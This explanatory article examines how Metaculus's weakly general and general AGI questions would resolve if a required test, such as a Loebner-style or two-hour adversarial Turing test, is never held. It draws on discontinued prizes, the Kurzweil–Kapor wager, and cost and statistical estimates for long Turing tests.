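# Resolving AGI forecasting questions when the required test is never conducted

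## What do these AGI questions ask for, and how can a required test go missing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could handle most of the intellectual tasks people can, rather than a program built for one of them. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they are predicting different things. Some of the most widely quoted dates come from two questions that users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, have been answering since 2020. Each question lists four tests and asks when a single AI system will have met all of them. A question that resolves only when one system meets every item on a list is a *bundle question*.

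A bundle question is attractive because it replaces an argument about the word "intelligence" with a checklist. But someone has to go through the checklist, and neither question's text assigns anyone to do it.

### How a forecasting platform settles a question

A forecasting platform publishes questions about future events, combines its users' probabilities into one forecast, and scores their accuracy. On Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started, users enter probabilities directly instead of buying and selling as they would on a prediction market. The site takes the median of these probabilities, giving recent entries more weight. If a question asks *when* something will happen, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. The *community median*, which is the number other people quote, is the date by which the combined forecast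 gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

Every question has *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that determine how it ends and how its forecasters are scored. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract in which forecasters who take part agree to the terms on which the platform will judge them. A question *resolves* when an administrator, a staff member authorized to do this, records an outcome under those criteria. The forecasters then receive their scores. If a question asks when something will happen, the outcome is normally a date. If the facts or the wording do not support an answer, administrators can end the question as Ambiguous or Annulled without scoring anyone.

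Metaculus scores forecasts logarithmically. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster on a yes-or-no question scores ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Certainty in the right answer scores zero, and the score falls steeply as *p* shrinks. On a date question, the score is ln *f*(*x*), where *x* is the date to which the question resolves and *f*(*x*) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at that date. The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters can't expect to gain by entering anything other than what they believe. For example, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points on the site's baseline scale if they enter 80%, but only 21 if they enter 90%.

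Forecasters earn points, though, for predicting how the question will resolve. On most questions, this is nearly the same as predicting the event itself. When a question depends on a test that may never be run, the two predictions can differ by years, and a forecaster who wants a good score has to predict what test organizers and administrators will do as well as how machines will progress.

The points may not matter much to anyone forecasting on these two questions. Metaculus averages each score over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zeros. Both AGI questions are scheduled to run for about 180 years. If the older one resolved in September 2027, a forecast that had stood since the first day would have earned its score over 7.6 of those years, or roughly 4%.

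### Two lists of four tests

The older question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. The more demanding one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199.

Dated copies are the best source for the exact wording. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has the full text of the weakly general question in a copy from March 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the general question's tests as they stood on 15 March 2026.

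| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande | At least 90% mean accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects |
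| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on the full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% on the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, first answer only |
| Game or workshop | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

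In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Silver Prize was part of a contest for conversation programs that has since closed. In an *adversarial* Turing test, the organizers tell the judges to try hard to expose the machine, here by asking "interesting and difficult questions" that favor the human participants. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can match to the right noun only by understanding the situation. The SAT is the American college entrance exam, and the 75th percentile meant a score of 600 in 2016. MMLU is the common name for a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which the criteria identify only by its authorship.

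The second list allows harder tasks than the first. According to the first list's text, a typical college-educated person should find every task on it easy, while tasks on the second need only be doable by "at least some humans". Only the second list includes a physical task.

Metaculus originally published the first question as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, with the same four tests word for word. The phrase "weakly general" came later, so *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported a forecast of 2036 for the "first AGI". It added that the tests posed an easier problem than full human-level intelligence. Anyone comparing old and new quotations should check which of the two questions each came from.

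Both texts also require a "single unified software system", integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or to report its progress aloud while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude an entry "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems", each good at one item, and the text specifies that it does not add a test of introspection.

This clause makes a missing test harder to work around. Suppose one company's model has a published score on Winogrande, another company's has one on the SAT, and a university's program has explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Those results can't be combined to meet the criteria. Somebody has to show that one system can do all four things, including any that AI researchers no longer find interesting enough to try. The text does not settle whether a language model that hands the game over to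 a separate game-playing program counts as one system.

### Three routes to resolution

For the rest of the general question's text there is Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a mirror of the question on a prediction market, in a copy of 18 April 2026. It has three routes to resolution, and whichever comes first decides the matter:

1. direct demonstration of one system achieving all four criteria;
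2. a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system is able to meet them (a *developer statement*);
3. a majority vote of a *resolution committee*, made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith.

The mirror is behind Metaculus on at least one point. It still requires 75% on every MMLU task as well as the 90% average, while Longterm Wiki's capture from a month earlier has only the average. The three routes may therefore not read exactly the same on Metaculus today.

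Only the first route requires someone to have run all the tests. The second requires a developer to state that its system can satisfy the question's specific criteria, so announcing that it had built AGI would not be enough. Metaculus treats broader announcements of that kind separately. It asked whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and resolved that question as No. To resolve the question by the second route, a developer would have to assert, in effect, that its system could build the model Ferrari and hold out for two hours against hostile judges. A company seems unlikely to make such a statement unless someone asks for it.

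In the general question, the remaining route is a committee vote, and the text does not require a demonstration, a claim or a dispute before it. In principle, three people could meet, look at whatever evidence exists and rule that a system qualifies, even if the Turing test was never held.

The weakly general question has narrower resolution terms than the general one. It resolves by demonstration or by developer statement, and the author and two experts vote only "in case of contention" over whether a given system meets the criteria. On a natural reading, someone must first propose a system and someone else must object. If nobody runs the missing test and no developer makes a statement, the general question can still resolve, but the weakly general one may not. The text sets no threshold for contention, so a forecaster who argued in the comments that an existing system already qualifies,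 and met with disagreement, could plausibly say that the condition had been met.

### Ability and demonstration

Most items in the criteria concern what a system is able to do, and a developer statement is also about ability, but a direct demonstration is an event. It helps to date the two separately. The *capability date* is when a system able to pass the required tests first exists. The *demonstration date* is when someone shows that it passes, in a way the resolution criteria accept.

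Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in March 2027 that could pass all four tests of the general question. It publishes a report on the model in June 2027. Three of the tests soon follow, but nobody holds the two-hour Turing test until February 2029, when a university recruits judges and the model passes. The capability date is March 2027 and the demonstration date is February 2029.

The question would probably resolve to June 2027 rather than to either of them, provided the laboratory's report described the relevant capabilities well enough. Both texts set the resolution date by the first public account of the qualifying system and what it can do, which may be as informal as a talk or a press release, even if the judgment that the system qualifies comes later. Metaculus has a similar rule for date questions in general. Forecasters predict when the criteria will be satisfied, and administrators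 may decide the question later, once the evidence is conclusive.

So a late test doesn't have to make the resolution date late, because a ruling in 2029 can be backdated to 2027. But backdating requires a judgment that the system qualifies, and if the test never happens, that judgment may never be made. Without the university in the example, there is no direct demonstration. The question then stays open unless the developers make their statement or the committee votes, even though a machine that meets its terms has existed since March 2027.

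Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026. A copy of the Metaculus question list from that day shows live forecasts for both, whereas settled questions are labelled "Resolved". The weakly general question had about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The general question had about 1,900 forecasters and a median forecast of 8 November 2030, with the middle half between 26 March 2028 and October 2036.

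The first of those ranges began a month in the past. A quarter of the combined forecast's probability fell before 23 September 2026, although the question was still open in late October. That is reasonable under the dating rule, because a forecaster may think that a qualifying system is already public and that the ruling has yet to come. Some of that probability may also come from forecasts that people neglected to update, since a Metaculus forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it.

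Other forecasts also need a date for this event because they measure time from it. One question asks how many months will pass between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, with a median forecast of 28.1 months. A series of others asks about the state of the world "five years after AGI", from extreme poverty to world output.

### How a test goes missing

Sometimes nobody organizes the test. For the two-hour adversarial Turing test, someone has to recruit and instruct judges and human participants, run the two-hour sessions and publish the result, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who want a forecasting question settled. The model Ferrari test has the same problem, and someone also has to pay for a robot. Testing a system on *Montezuma's Revenge* is cheaper, but someone still has to be interested in whether a general-purpose system can learn an Atari game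 in under 100 hours, and then record how many rooms it reached.

A test can also take place without the public learning the result. Winogrande, MMLU and APPS are sets of problems with known answers, so outsiders can run them on any system they can access. Only the developer can run them on an unreleased system, and it may not publish the score. Developers may also stop reporting an old benchmark once they prefer to advertise harder ones. Even when a system is on public sale, outsiders can rarely check the SAT item's limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, because they seldom see that data.

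A required test can also go missing because its organizer stops running it. Metaculus' general rules come closest to anticipating this case. If a source that a question relies on becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, administrators will "make a best effort to replace it with a functional equivalent", unless the question's text rules that out. Yet Metaculus also lists the loss of an expected data source among its reasons for resolving a question as Ambiguous. The weakly general question calls for a Turing test "of the type that would win" the Loebner Silver Prize, which does not obviously require anyone to be awarding the prize, though somebody must know what type of test that was.

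## What happened to questions tied to a prize that was discontinued?

The American inventor Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, where ten judges at terminals exchanged text with four people and several programs. Bawagan (2021) wrote in *Physics World* that the organizers restricted the topics to party conversation because the programs were so limited.

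In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at one of Loebner's contests, reports that Loebner required only that the organizers hold a contest every year and award a prize at each one. There was therefore always a winner, whether or not the winning program had deceived anybody. In later years, the most human-like program earned a bronze medal, but a program had to meet a fixed standard to earn silver or gold.

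### Did anyone win the silver medal?

To win the silver medal, a program had to fool half the judges in a text conversation. The medal came with $25,000, and nobody had won it when the International Herald Tribune (2001) described the terms. The gold medal, worth $100,000, also required sound and vision. IOL, a South African news site, reported on the 2008 contest that silver required fooling half the judges in a longer version of the test.

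The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), from the organizers of that year's contest, is the best evidence that the medal went unclaimed. Each of the four judges met four programs, one per round, alongside a human, and had to decide which was the computer. No program fooled them, and the university stated that "the Silver Medal was not awarded". Bruce Wilcox's program Rosette won the bronze.

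The organizers' own statement covers only 2011, so the evidence for other years is second-hand. Discover Magazine's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, on the 2008 contest, reported that nobody had ever won silver or gold. The top program that year came relatively close, fooling three of the twelve judges, three short of half, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*. The contest continued to produce bronze winners from 2012 to 2018, and a $25,000 award for passing a Turing test would have made the news. It is therefore very likely that nobody ever won the silver medal.

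Bawagan's history of the Loebner contest could mislead a reader because it includes Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which fooled 30% of judges in 2014. A different program, Rose, won the contest that year, and fooling 30% of judges would not have been enough for silver.

In 2019 the organizers changed the format. Over four days in Swansea, members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with 17 programs, knowing in advance that none was human. Nobody could win a silver medal under this format, because a program can't fool people who already know what it is. The 2019 contest was the last. Bawagan attributed the lack of a 2020 contest to the pandemic and, in May 2021, still described the prize as an annual event with its top award on offer. Because the end of the prize looked like a postponement, it was easy to keep writing questions about it.

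### Three questions about one medal

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest. Five people entered forecasts. Their median was July 2031, with the middle half of the probability between May 2026 and June 2037. The question was due to stay open until March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 27 October 2021, and nobody received a score.

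Metaculus recorded no reason for resolving the question as Ambiguous in 2021, but the most likely one is that the contest had stopped and nobody was left to award the medal. Metaculus did not add a separate Annulled outcome for questions whose text fails to cover the facts until April 2023, so in 2021 it had to use Ambiguous for those too. The administrators could instead have decided that a medal from a discontinued contest would never be awarded and resolved the question as after 2100, an outcome to which the forecasters had given a probability of 0.5%. Five forecasters are too few to tell us much about Metaculus users in general, but these five were evidently predicting when a machine would be good enough, assuming the contest would still exist.

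Far more people took part in Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*. By December 2024 the site had stopped taking forecasts on it and listed it as awaiting resolution, with 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60%. It is unclear whether or how it has since been resolved. The title puts "silver" in quotation marks and asks about passing a test, which suggests that an equivalent test might count without a medal. The 60% forecast would support that reading if people were still forecasting well after the contest ended, since few would give such odds to an award from a defunct prize. If forecasting closed earlier, the forecast may have been made before the prize was discontinued. In either case, the question's deadline lets an administrator resolve it as No if no system passed in time, whereas the medal question asked only for the date of an event that might never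 happen.

The weakly general AI question has no deadline in this decade, and it asks only for a test "of the type that would win" the Loebner Silver Prize, so it can resolve without anyone winning the prize. Anthony used that phrase from the start, in January 2020, when the prize still appeared to be running. If he had written "wins the Loebner Silver Prize", the question would have lost one of its four tests within months, and administrators would have had to repair or abandon a question that more than a thousand people went on to forecast. The 2021 question could still be open today if it had asked when a system would pass a test of that type.

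Asking whether a program would have won a discontinued prize keeps the question usable, but it replaces a recorded event, the award of a medal, with a hypothetical. The answer then depends on how closely a substitute test resembles the old contest, and on which year's contest it should resemble.

At least one other question depends on the answer. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how long after that event an AGI system will be developed, so resolving it requires agreement on when the test was passed. Its 41 forecasters predicted a gap of 1.3 years, and Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in 2075.

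### What would a test "of the type" contain?

The most useful reconstruction of the rules is *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong based on archived rules for the contests up to 2018. The finals had four judges, four programs, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes in an instant-messaging format. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges, which meant fooling the judge in two of its four conversations.

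The author considered this the hardest item in the weakly general question, because a judge who finds a weak point can spend the rest of the conversation on it. The author held this opinion in May 2023, about much weaker models than today's, but the description of the format still holds. However, earlier contests were different.

| Contest | Conversation | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Restricted topics | Ten |
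| 2004–2007 | Unrestricted, more than 20 minutes for each pair | Specialists and journalists |
| 2008 final | Unrestricted, five minutes for each pair | Twelve |
| 2011 and 2018 | Unrestricted, 25 minutes for each pair | Four |
| 2019 | Open sessions with programs only | Members of the public and a jury |

The figures for 2004–2007 come from Shah (2009), who helped run several of the contests and dated the end of restricted topics to 1995. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* describes the 2008 final, which was based on the five minutes of questioning Turing mentioned.

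The length of the test matters because, if five minutes is enough, a system may already have passed. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, according to Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*, a Polish report on a study published in May 2026. Someone could cite the five-minute final in 2008 to argue that this meets the criterion. But according to IOL's report on that contest, the silver medal required a longer test, so the final is a poor precedent for it. On the stronger reading, the test must last 20 to 25 minutes, shared between the program and the human.

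The required share of judges is less of a problem, although accounts of the prizes conflict. According to BBC live coverage of one contest, a program that fooled half the judges would win $100,000 and end the competition. This combines the gold medal's prize and its effect on the competition with the silver medal's threshold. The 2001 and 2008 reports and the reconstruction from the archived rules all tie the one-half threshold to silver, so the BBC page is probably a simplification.

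A more serious difficulty is that fooling half of four judges is a very noisy standard. Suppose a program imitates people so well that each judge can only guess and has an even chance of picking the wrong party. The program fools at least two judges in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of verdicts, so this perfect imitator wins silver 69% of the time and fails almost one contest in three. The LessWrong author noticed this problem but found no rule that dealt with it. A much weaker program that each judge catches 70% of the time still has a 35% chance of fooling at least two of four. With twelve judges, as in 2008, the weaker program's chance of fooling at least half falls to 12%, but the perfect imitator's is still only 61%.

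A single contest on the Loebner pattern would thus be weak evidence in either direction. The weakly general question requires more than one success, since it uses the word "reliably", which it does not define. If "reliably" meant winning three contests in a row, a perfect imitator would manage it about one time in three. A sensible organizer would run many more conversations and measure how often judges choose the program. That would be a better test than the one Loebner's organizers ran, but somebody could object that it is a different test.

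The choice of judges also affects the result. In 2011 Exeter's main panel included a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, a second academic and two journalists. In the university's junior contest, schoolboys had ten minutes with each program. They too identified the machine every time, but they ranked the programs quite differently. Tutor, which came last in the main contest, tied for first. The LessWrong author could not determine how much the judges and the human participants knew about one another. A judge who knows the human can ask about things they share, which makes the contest much harder for the program.

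Some of the old conditions are not worth reviving. Exeter told entrants that their programs would run on a PC with 6 GB of memory, which is far too little for today's leading language models. It seems reasonable to drop this condition because it has nothing to do with conversation. Until 2017, text appeared one character at a time, so judges could watch the other party type. This condition is harder to dismiss because typing gives a judge something else to examine, but the final contests with human participants didn't use it.

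Another question is what a developer may do to prepare a system. Steve Worswick, who built the five-time winner Mitsuku, told Bawagan that he had to "dumb down" his entry each year, because a program that instantly gives the exact population of Norway is easy to recognize as a machine. The LessWrong author expected an unmodified language model to fail for the same reason and thought that instructions or some extra training could correct it. Instructions should be acceptable under the requirement of a single unified system, since the same model can receive different ones for the SAT. Extra training is more doubtful, because if a company trains one copy of its model to pass as a person and uses another for the mathematics, a skeptic could fairly say that no single system met every requirement.

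An organizer could avoid these disputes by holding unrestricted text conversations of at least 25 minutes, pairing the program with a human each time, recruiting judges who know what to look for, and repeating the test until the success rate was clear. The result would be hard to reject. If the test were shorter or smaller, the question's resolution could depend on its three-person vote for contested cases.

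### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The weakly general question draws on a second discontinued contest, the Winograd Schema Challenge. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Its pronoun puzzles have right answers, so a program can't succeed by winning over judges. The speech-recognition company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 to the first system to win, as Scientific American reported. The organizers planned the contest for October 2015 and postponed it twice.

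The contest finally took place on 11 July 2016, at a conference on artificial intelligence. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that four contestants attempted a first round of 60 pronoun problems taken from literary texts. The best of them, Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 58% right, which was too low for a prize or a second round. The sponsor later withdrew, and the organizers never ran the contest again. An encyclopedia article, *Winograd Schema Challenge*, adds that they had scheduled another for 2018 but canceled it because too few people wanted to take part.

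Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) asked whether the 2018 edition would show significant progress, and 72 people gave this a 33% chance. That edition never took place, and the question resolved as Ambiguous on 13 June 2018. Three days later, Metaculus opened a question about the next edition, Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018). That edition never took place either, and the question also resolved as Ambiguous, on 31 December 2020.

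The 77 people who answered the question expected a best score of 88.7%, and Metaculus recorded the middle half of their forecast as 81.7% to 93.0%. This looks like a fairly good prediction of what machines could do, since Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several systems had passed 90% on problems of this kind by 2019. The comparison is imperfect because those systems had trained on similar puzzles, whereas the contest would have set new ones. The forecasters seem to have judged the pace of research about right, but they got no credit for it because the question was about a score in a contest that nobody held.

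The weakly general question avoids this problem by accepting a score on a dataset such as Winogrande, which doesn't require a contest. Its Turing test item is worded similarly but has no dataset to score against.

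## What would a long adversarial Turing test take, and has anyone run one?

The general AI question requires a two-hour conversation test, almost five times as long as a round of the later Loebner contests. The best guide to what that would involve is a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who predicted that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who took the other side. Kapor and Kurzweil's *By 2029 no computer* (2002) sets out the terms. It is the first entry on Long Bets, a register of public wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

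### The rules of the wager

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (KurzweilAI, 2002) gives the full rules. The committee in charge has three members. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone in their place, and they pick a third member who holds a middle position. If they can't agree, the foundation picks. The committee then appoints three judges and three human participants, known as foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

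In each trial, every judge interviews four candidates, the computer and the three foils, by text chat for two hours each. That makes eight hours of interviewing for each judge and 24 hours in all. Foils and computer alike may invent a life story. Each judge then calls each candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

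1. at least two of the three judges call it human;
2. its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

A session consists of at least three such trials. Any committee member or the foundation can call a session, and whoever calls it supplies the computer. A member who wants a session before the final one in 2029 must also find the money for it. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two early sessions if they would be too much work. The rules are written as if a final session will happen, but they don't name anyone to pay for it.

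Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, even if nobody holds the test. Neither Metaculus AGI question has a default like this before the end of the 22nd century.

The rules bar anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced from serving as a judge or foil, and they give "the use of an external computer" as an example of enhancement. Read strictly, this would prevent a judge in 2029 from using a chatbot to help identify the machine contestant. Kurzweil and Kapor can amend the rules by agreement, but only to fix something inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to what Turing intended.

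### How the Metaculus tests differ

Metaculus has a separate question about the conversation test alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Its author, Matthew Barnett, defined "long" to mean that the AI talks with judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human participants try to show that they are human.

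| | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | General AI question | Long, informed, adversarial question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours for each interview, 24 hours for a trial | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours with judges |
| Media | Text only | Text, images and audio files | Any, provided natural language is allowed |
| Instructions to judges | Left to the committee | Ask interesting and difficult questions, and unmask the computer | Make a good-faith attempt to unmask the AI |
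| Pass mark | Two of three judges call it human, and it ranks level with or above two of three foils | None stated | At least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants |
| Organizer | The committee and the Long Now Foundation | Anyone, if administrators think the test well designed | Anyone, if a credible document reports it and administrators accept it |

The general question's item is the least specific. In the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, it gives no number of judges or pass mark, and it doesn't make clear whether the two hours apply to each conversation or to the whole test. A very small version would have one judge chat with a person and a machine side by side for two hours, which would take four hours of human time. Administrators might well refuse to call that well designed, but the item doesn't rule it out in advance.

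Barnett's question has the most demanding judges but a fairly lenient pass mark. With three human participants, 20% rounds up to one, so the machine only has to seem more human than one person to half the judges. The wager requires it to seem at least as human as two of the three.

The wager's interviews consist of text messages, but the general question requires that participants be able to send pictures and recordings. The wager's test, the only long one anyone has planned, would therefore not meet the general question's terms as written, and would count only if administrators found it "sufficiently similar". It might not satisfy Barnett's question either, since the wager does not require expert judges. An organizer could satisfy both Metaculus questions with one test by recruiting expert judges and letting them use an ordinary messaging app.

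Sound may be the harder addition for a machine. *Human or Machine?* (2026) measured how often judges of recorded dialogues mistook speech systems for people. The best score among conversational systems was 30.8% in English, against 86.7% for human speakers, and 23.0% against 70.0% in Chinese. Text-to-speech programs, which only read scripts, reached 37.8% in English and 36.6% in Chinese. Newer models have since replaced some of the systems in the study, such as GPT-4o. A voice message is also easier to fake than a live conversation, because the system can prepare it in advance, but it still gives a judge evidence that a text-only test doesn't.

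### Why one trial says little

The general question requires a system to pass "reliably", but its text also accepts a single demonstration as sufficient. Those are very different standards.

A machine that fools each of three judges with probability one half, independently of the others, meets the wager's first condition half the time, because it fools two or more judges in four of the eight equally likely sets of verdicts. An observer who sees one success can't tell this machine from a much better one, such as one that fools each judge 80% of the time and meets the condition in about 90% of trials.

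The ranking condition makes the result depend even more on chance. Suppose a machine imitates humans so well that each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. Each judge then mistakes it for a human three times in four, and it meets the first condition 84% of the time. It meets the ranking condition whenever its median rank is 3 or 4, which happens half the time, and in a few cases where its median rank is 2 and only one foil did better, for a total of 56%. In this setup, any machine that meets the ranking condition also meets the first, so a machine that nobody can tell from a human fails 44% of trials.

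The way the trials in a session combine therefore matters, but the rules don't specify it. If passing any one of three trials is enough, the perfect imitator wins the session 92% of the time. If it must pass two, its chance is 59%, and if it must pass all three, 18%. The committee can write detailed procedures and would presumably settle this in advance, and its choice would strongly affect who wins the bet.

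Under Barnett's pass mark, a perfect imitator facing the same panel would succeed 84% of the time, because only two of the judges need to rank it above last place.

As with the Loebner contest, pooling the judges' verdicts over many trials makes more sense than counting passes. An organizer can then compare how often the judges call the machine human with how often they call the foils human. Each trial of the wager's design gives three verdicts on the machine. The table below assumes that the machine fools two-thirds of its judges and gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate.

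| Trials | Verdicts on the machine | Plausible true rate | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21% to 94% | 144 | $9,600 |
| 3 | 9 | 35% to 88% | 272 | $20,800 |
| 8 | 24 | 47% to 82% | 592 | $48,800 |
| 32 | 96 | 57% to 75% | 2,128 | $183,200 |

A single trial leaves almost everything open. Eight trials would roughly halve the range, and 32 would halve it again.

The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they treat every verdict as independent. Judges in the same trial meet the same foils, so one unusually dull foil can help the machine with all three judges. A fair series also needs new judges for each trial. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a tester who has identified the AI in one round may expect similar behavior in the next. In a wager session the computer stays the same from trial to trial, so a returning judge would know its habits.

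### What it would cost

The labor figures assume that each trial takes 64 person-hours. The three judges spend a total of 24 hours interviewing. The three foils spend 18 hours being interviewed, because each talks to every judge for two hours, and the judges' other six hours are with the computer. Each of these six people also needs an hour to hear the instructions and vote, and two organizers each work an eight-hour day. Preparation takes another 80 hours once, which is probably too little for a long series. Judges and foils earn $100 an hour and organizers $50. The cost of running the model is small enough to ignore.

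On these assumptions, a minimal session costs about as much as the wager's stake, and a series of 32 trials takes roughly one person's working year. That is a lot for a university group to spend on an old benchmark, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it.

Recruiting participants could be harder than paying for the test. A series of 32 trials with new people each time would need 192 participants. Barnett's question requires them all to be experts in AI, and the wager requires that the judges have never heard of the foils. Meeting both conditions could be difficult because many people in the field know one another's names.

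### Has anyone run one?

Searches of research papers, the web and news reports found no Turing test of an hour or more in 2025 or 2026. They could easily have missed an unpublished test inside a company, or one described in other terms.

The longest recent tests are much shorter. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* announced research using limits of five and 15 minutes. Kaber, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with no time limit. Their judges took 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 correctly identified the machine, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. That model is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how a current one would do. But the judges chose to stop after about an eighth of the two hours that the general question requires, so an organizer who wants the full two hours will have to require them.

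*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) instead put several people and several AI systems into a conversation together. The people told humans from machines with 72% accuracy, while AI systems given the same task were right 47% of the time. One obvious clue was that the machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. Better instructions might make them shorter, though the experimenters had already given each model a prompt defining its personality.

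A two-hour test may not be much harder for a machine than a 15-minute one. The closest evidence comes from tests in which one language model imitated another and a model acting as judge tried to tell them apart. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), when Google's Gemini posed as Anthropic's Claude, Claude detected it 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. A weak judge, a Ministral model, did no better with extra turns. If human judges are similar, a longer test helps them only when they know what to look for, and most of the benefit may come early. A half-hour test with expert judges could then be harder than a two-hour test with undergraduates.

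On the other side, some weaknesses take time to appear. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that people who use chatbots over long periods complain most about lapses in memory and continuity. It also notes that the prompts that win Turing tests have to supply the model with news from after its training ended, and a judge with two hours can ask about a lot of news. According to the paper, no known study has had judges deal with an AI copy of a person over weeks or months to see when they would detect it. Nobody has published data on two-hour tests either, which fall between the short tests researchers have run and the longer studies they have only proposed.

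### Why not?

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) limited its test to five minutes and used non-expert judges because that is the most widely accepted reading of Turing's paper. It left longer tests and other kinds of judges to future work, but noted that longer tests might be more demanding. Some researchers also see little value in the exercise. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a Cambridge research center's summary of an article in *Science*, describes the test as "largely abandoned as a formal AI benchmark years ago". The article argues that asking whether AI can imitate or replace a person is the wrong way to measure progress.

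No explanation from a developer has been found, so any claim about the companies' motives is conjecture. Traders have speculated about them on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year an AI could pass a high-quality Turing test. One did not think any tests were planned, and doubted that building such a deceptive AI would be wise or easy. Another was sure that nobody would ever train a system to lie as well as the test requires.

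The second trader's claim is too strong. In the short tests at UC San Diego, the models passed as human without special training when given a prompt describing a persona, and did much worse without it. Any outsider with access to a model can write such a prompt. The persona might not hold up for two hours, and a model trained to be honest might drop it when a judge pressed, but the risk of failure doesn't explain why nobody would try. More likely, developers have little to gain from success. A developer would spend weeks proving that its product can deceive experts, which is unattractive to advertise, and would have no new capability to sell afterwards.

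### Will the wager's test take place by 2029?

Both parties have refused to let an easier test decide the bet. In 2014, after the organizers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test was rigorous enough to settle the bet. Kapor replied "Not at all", according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil also rejected the claim, although he stood to gain from accepting it. According to The Daily Dot, he wrote that he was disappointed in the organizer for making the claim, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

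In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil still expected a machine to pass by 2029 and thought the date might even be conservative. The article, which draws on an interview published by an investment firm, does not mention arranging the test. The most recent statement found from Kapor and the foundation is the 2014 exchange, but the search did not specifically cover their remarks since 2024.

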